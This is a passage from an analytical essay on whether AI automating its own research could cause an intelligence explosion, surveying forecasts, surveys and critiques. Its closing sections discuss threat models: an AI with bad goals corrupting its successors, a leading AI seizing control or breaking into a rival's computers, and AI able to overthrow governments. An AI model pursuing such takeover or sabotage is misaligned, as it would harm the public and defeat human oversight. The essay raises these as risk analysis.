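Data from OpenAI suggest much smaller returns. Naam (2026) reports in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that the company's use of AI text per researcher, measured in tokens, rose 124-fold, while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. Each doubling of tokens therefore came with about 7% more experiments.

If OpenAI's supply of chips limits how many experiments it can run, even excellent AI researchers couldn't run many more. They could still choose better ones, which is the skill TasteVal measures. OpenAI's figures are good evidence that using more AI doesn't increase research in proportion, but they don't measure how much more the company learned from each experiment.

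Naam argues that adding agents also brings diminishing returns. Large teams of agents solve many problems faster, but in the experiments he examines, adding agents greatly improves a team's ability to solve harder problems at first, then barely improves it. Models that predict an intelligence explosion assume much larger gains from extra agents. Naam extends the measured curves to a billion agents, far beyond the data, and acknowledges that the evidence is more limited than he would like.

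A calculation shows why the returns could shrink so quickly. Suppose each agent proposes one idea, the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, and someone can always recognise the best. With ten agents, the best idea is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.2 for a thousand agents, 4.9 for a million and about 6 for a billion. Going from ten agents to a billion, a hundred million times as many, only quadruples the best idea's distance above the mean.

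The gain from adding agents is very different if a problem requires one rare idea. An idea six standard deviations above the mean occurs about once in a billion attempts. Ten agents making one attempt each would have about one chance in a hundred million of finding it, and a billion agents would have a 63% chance. Large teams should therefore help most when a computer can check every attempt, as in mathematics. Many people credit a large swarm of agents with OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, though that doesn't show how many agents were necessary. The calculation assumes independent attempts, and copies of one model may share blind spots.

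Even if Naam is right about large teams, AI could speed up research in other ways. Cotra compares a tenfold gain in research labour to giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes outside, and doubts that Anthropic could have matched this by hiring any number of people. One person with ten times as long can use each result to plan the next step, which ten people working at once can't. Naam's evidence is about the number of agents, so it is a poor guide to the gains from faster or more capable ones.

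### A single speed-up or a loop that sustains itself

AI might double the pace of research once and then add nothing more. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) expects something closer to this, with real self-improvement that never becomes a fast takeoff. In the growth equations, a fixed boost from AI would fade. Suppose a company had to double its research effort each year to keep up its pace. If AI doubles that pace, the company gets through two years' worth of ideas in one, so its effort must grow fourfold each year to maintain the new pace. If hiring and new chips still only double its effort each year, AI's contribution must also double every year to prevent a slowdown.

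A doubled pace that lasted for several years would therefore be evidence that AI's contribution kept growing. Anthropic's one year of data is too little to show this. Even several years of data would not prove that the loop sustains itself, because companies train each new model with more computing power. A model might be a better researcher than its predecessor mainly because the company bought more chips.

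Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the loop into three links. More capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. The overall strength of the loop is the product of the strengths of these links. For example, a 1% gain in capability might add 3% to research labour, each 1% of labour might add 0.5% to research effort, and each 1% of effort might add 0.5% to capability. Each 1% gain in capability would then lead to a further gain of 0.75%, so the gains would shrink with each round without outside help. If the last figure were 0.7% instead of 0.5%, the further gain would be 1.05% and the loop would sustain itself.

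METR's findings made Davidson much more confident in the link from capability to labour, since a moderate rise in capability seems to have brought a large rise in useful labour. They increased his confidence in the link from labour to effort by less. Progress doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that chips already limit everything, but a chip shortage could still limit progress later. Tadepalli's argument weakens even this conclusion, because extra chips for experiments may have contributed to the doubling. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but that Anthropic removed the analysis behind that judgement.

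Experiments could test the whole loop more directly. A company could give successive models the same chips, the same time and the same task of improving a small AI system, then let each improved system take over as the researcher. If the loop sustained itself, equal gains would take no longer in later rounds, and if it accelerated, they would come sooner each round. If they took longer each time, earlier progress must have depended on more chips or on people. Even if the loop succeeded with small systems, its discoveries might not work in the largest models.

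For research at full scale, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies track how many researchers they have, how those researchers spend their time and how they divide their computing power, and that they run randomised trials comparing human and AI research. With such records, outsiders could estimate how much of a speed-up came from AI and how much from extra chips. Companies may be reluctant to share these records. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and capabilities research, but the company dropped that part of the assessment midway.

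Davidson thinks it is still uncertain whether the loop will sustain an acceleration. Even if it doesn't, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast, and he doubts society could handle that.

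## Takeoff forecasts, surveys and where they place the ceiling

Forecasting a takeoff requires estimating how strongly AI can speed up its own improvement and guessing how far that improvement can go. Even forecasters who expect a very fast takeoff assume a ceiling, so they, like the sceptics, predict an S-curve.

### Two forecasts with a ceiling

Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden's 2025 forecast, *how quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, starts when AI can do all AI research and assumes that the stock of chips stays fixed from then on. It depends on three uncertain numbers:

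- Software at first improves 2 to 32 times as fast as it has in recent years.
- The returns to research, r, start between 0.4 and 3.6 and shrink as software nears its limits.
- Software can become between 10^6 and 10^16 times as efficient before it reaches those limits.

After sampling many combinations, Davidson and Houlden put the chance of more than three years of AI progress in less than one year at about 60%, and the chance of more than ten years of progress in that time at about 20%. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, about half of which came from better software and half from more computing power. With chips fixed, all the progress has to come from software, so three years of progress requires six years' worth of software gains.

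A simple calculation shows where the 60% comes from. Suppose the loop grew neither stronger nor weaker, so software kept its initial pace for a year. Three years of progress would then require an initial speed-up of at least sixfold. If the initial speed-up is equally likely to fall within each doubling between 2 and 32, the chance of that is 60%. Ten years of progress would require a twentyfold speed-up, which has a 17% chance. Both figures are close to the published ones, so the forecast depends more on the assumed initial speed-up than on any later acceleration.

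The ceiling matters more for the extreme outcomes. If effective compute normally grows about tenfold a year, the assumed limits are 6 to 16 years of progress away at that rate. The lowest limit rules out ten years of progress by assumption but allows three.

Acceleration also ends long before the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2 and falls by the same amount with every tenfold gain in efficiency, reaching zero at the ceiling, it drops below 1 a sixth of the way there. From then on, each doubling takes longer than the last. With the lowest ceiling, r reaches that point after a tenfold gain, and with the highest, after a gain of nearly 500-fold.

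The range for the ceiling is the least certain part of the forecast. One of the forecasters set it by interviewing people about how far AI might surpass the efficiency of the human brain, then asking others to review the guesses. He later agreed with a commenter that the true uncertainty is much larger than the model assumes, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. But a wider range could also extend downwards, and a ceiling less than three years of progress away would rule out even the milder result.

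The *AI Futures Model* (2025) is by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. In the model's first stage, AI takes over all of a company's coding. In the second, it matches the best human researcher's "research taste", or skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. In the third, it improves itself without human help until it levels off at the limits of intelligence.

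Research taste drives the last stage because better coding helps less and less once a company runs short of chips for experiments. If taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, each doubling of capability takes less time than the one before. In some simulations, AI goes from matching the best researcher to superintelligence within months. In others, progress stops accelerating, and AI needs more chips to reach superintelligence.

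The model's definition of superintelligence is modest compared with Chalmers's hundredfold multiple. A superintelligence exceeds the best human by twice the best human's lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. On a scale where the median professional is at 0 and the best human is at 1, that puts superintelligence at 3. A ceiling at 2 would make it impossible, however strong the loop was. A ceiling at 10 or 1,000 would make little difference to when AI reaches 3, unless progress slowed well before the ceiling.

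| | Davidson and Houlden | AI Futures Model |
|---|---|---|
| What grows | efficiency of AI software | coding ability, research taste and effective compute |
| Computing power | fixed | can keep growing |
| Ceiling | 10^6 to 10^16 times the starting efficiency | the limits of intelligence |
| What weakens the loop | falling r as software nears its limits | harder ideas and too few chips for experiments |
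| Main result | 60% chance of over three years of progress in under a year; 20% chance of over ten | 26% chance of going from automated coding to superintelligence in under a year; 43% in under three |

The model's percentages use the settings of Eli Lifland, one of its authors. After allowing for what the model leaves out, he estimates 30% and 60%. He adjusts the three-year figure more because automated chip design, chip production and other work might carry AI to superintelligence even if the software loop were too weak to do so. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo considers the model the best so far of an intelligence explosion, but trusts its takeoff speeds less than its dates.

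### How the dates have moved

The dates have changed a great deal in a year. In December 2025, Lifland's median for fully automated coding was mid-2032, with a one-in-ten chance that it would come after 2085. The group's new model gave dates three to five years later than its previous one, mostly because of better modelling rather than new evidence. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved the dates earlier. Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because time horizons were doubling faster than the group had thought.

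By August the group doubted that any finite time horizon would mark the end of human coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways to set that point and preferred the one based on how much AI speeds up software engineers. Their dates barely changed. In response to METR's later assessment of Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that an AI able to replace every human researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. Until then Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given even odds that it would arrive before 2029.

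They published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, though they thought it very unlikely that any would undermine the main conclusions. The larger weakness is that the update relies on METR's estimate, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence supporting that estimate. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects several other forecasts revised after the same report. Because these forecasters all reacted to one report, their revisions provide less support than the same number of independent forecasts would.

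The group's record is mixed. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. Many sceptics did worse. Williams recalls a 2022 tournament in which forecasters with excellent records gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved one in July 2025. These results are a reason to take forecasts of rapid progress seriously, but they don't test forecasts of where progress will end.

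### What AI researchers expect

Surveys of AI researchers have found much more doubt, although the large ones are now old. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. They showed some respondents an argument for an intelligence explosion, which said that if AI did nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. Of these respondents, 12% said the argument was "quite likely" to be broadly correct, 17% said "likely", 21% "about even", 24% "unlikely" and 26% "quite unlikely".

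Grace's team surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023 and asked a few hundred of them the same question. The results were similar, with about three in ten again choosing one of the top two answers. The question doesn't mention a ceiling, so a researcher could, without contradiction, call the argument likely and still expect AI to level off a few years later.

Answers to such surveys also depend heavily on wording. The AI Futures Project points out that the median date for human-level AI in the 2023 survey was 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition used. Both surveys predate reasoning models and the evidence that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic.

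Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed 25 researchers at leading companies and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. University researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at companies. It is hard to know which group to trust more, because company researchers see results that outsiders don't but also have more reason to believe in their own products.

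### Will AI research fall as suddenly as mathematics?

Early in 2026 Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. By November, when he wrote *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027, mainly because of the speed of progress in mathematics. In 2024 models could barely solve any problems in a high-school competition, and two years later OpenAI's system solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

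Patel expects AI research to follow mathematics because it rewards the same strengths. Toby Ord had objected that AI can prove theorems but shows little sign of asking profound new questions. Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, and that AI companies need the ability even less than mathematicians do. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, while a company mainly wants a training method that works. His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which appeared in 2017. An AI researcher he knows says people could have invented it two years earlier by combining ideas already available.

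One critic, Cindy Wu, replied that most of the work lies in finding a score that captures real progress and can't be gamed, and then in making the training data. Patel suggests scoring models on how well they predict unseen text, how quickly they learn an unfamiliar video game, or whether they can work out general relativity when trained only on writing from before 1700. He also cites a study he paid for, which found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining since 2019 than better model designs did. Most of the improvement in public datasets came from filtering text and generating artificial text. Machine-learning researchers can do that work without expertise in other fields, so an automated researcher might be able to do it too.

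This is a good answer to the worry about data, but a company has to train a model with a new method before it can get any of these scores, and training costs far more than checking a proof. The most convenient score, which measures how well a model predicts text, also did not reflect most of the gains from reasoning models. AI research could therefore get much faster without matching the pace of mathematics.

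Patel thinks automated research could produce as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. Those models came out about six years apart, so his prediction falls between Davidson and Houlden's two thresholds. Their forecast implies that the chance of this much progress is between 20% and 60%.

Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% six months earlier. Patel cites this as evidence of acceleration, but Arvind Narayanan notes that Anthropic's chart still shows 0% at the highest level of automation, and that there are several steps between handing tasks to AI and making faster progress. He compares this to software engineering, where AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies. Those companies still need engineers, their output has risen only moderately, and it is unclear whether users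 are better off. He also worries that researchers who all consult similar models will have similar ideas, slowing the field even as each of them produces more.

The next year or two should help settle this. AI's share of research tasks could approach 100% without a jump in the rate of progress if Narayanan is right, but progress should speed up sharply as the last human tasks disappear if Patel is.

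Some of the disagreement is smaller than it looks. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) brought together Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the chess study that estimated r at 0.83. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he still gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts that chance above 50%. They agreed that either probability is high enough for society to need a plan.

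### Would a plateau make AI safe?

Smith doubts that the debate about AI safety should centre on an intelligence explosion, because AI could become dangerous without one if steady progress reached a high enough level or moved faster than people could respond. Nearly every discussion he hears in San Francisco is about whether recursive self-improvement is close and whether to slow AI down to prevent an explosion.

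Ord makes the point about speed with a deliberately undramatic case. Suppose self-improvement makes AI research ten times as fast but leaves the curve's shape unchanged. Any plateau is then exactly as high as it would have been, and arrives in a tenth of the time. Every year brings a decade of progress, and Ord gives several reasons why that would be dangerous:

- AI's abilities would probably advance faster than safety research, company deliberation and public understanding.
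- Each new model would be a larger jump, so society would have less chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems.
- A leading company's advantage over a rival a few months behind would grow, which could let one company or system take control.

He adds that having AI do the research is dangerous at any speed, because a single AI with bad goals could corrupt every system that came after it.

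A plateau protects people only if it lies below the level at which AI becomes dangerous, and that level may not be very high. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, once wrote a well-known argument for a slow takeoff. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he now gives a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI able to overthrow the government could exist within a year. If he is right about what such an AI could do, a ceiling just above that level would offer little protection.

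Flattening could still help a great deal in some cases, and the best for safety is a software explosion that ends early, after perhaps three years' worth of progress. Suppose a government needs two years to pass and enforce a new law. At ten times the normal pace, AI would make twenty years' worth of progress in that time. If software gains stopped after three years' worth, the jump would be over within about four months, and AI systems would change much more slowly for the rest of the two years. Further progress would depend mainly on new chips and data centres, which take years to build and are much harder to hide than a better algorithm.

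A plateau would also let rivals catch up. Suppose a company is six months ahead of its nearest competitor. Its research becomes ten times as fast, and the competitor's does the same six months later. The lead then equals five years of progress at the old pace. When the company reaches the ceiling, the competitor is still six months behind, but it draws level six months later. That might be too little time for the leader, or its AI, to turn better software into lasting control of factories and armies, but enough to break into the competitor's computers and stop it from catching up.

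Even if many AI systems ended up equally capable, people might be much weaker than all of them. A ceiling on each AI's ability doesn't limit the number of copies, and competition between AI systems would protect people only if some of those systems sided with people. Kokotajlo and Erdil also disagreed about how well AI systems that far exceed humanity in number and ability would treat us. Current systems mostly seem to behave well, but the two disagreed about how much that tells us about these more powerful successors.

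Williams is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics but finds none of their arguments decisive, so he wants collective decisions to give serious weight to the chance that the sceptics are wrong. Some of the restrictions Ord lists, such as a limit on how much AI's capabilities may rise each month or a compulsory pause at set levels, would suit that uncertainty because they would slow a dangerous rise without requiring anyone to know where the ceiling is.
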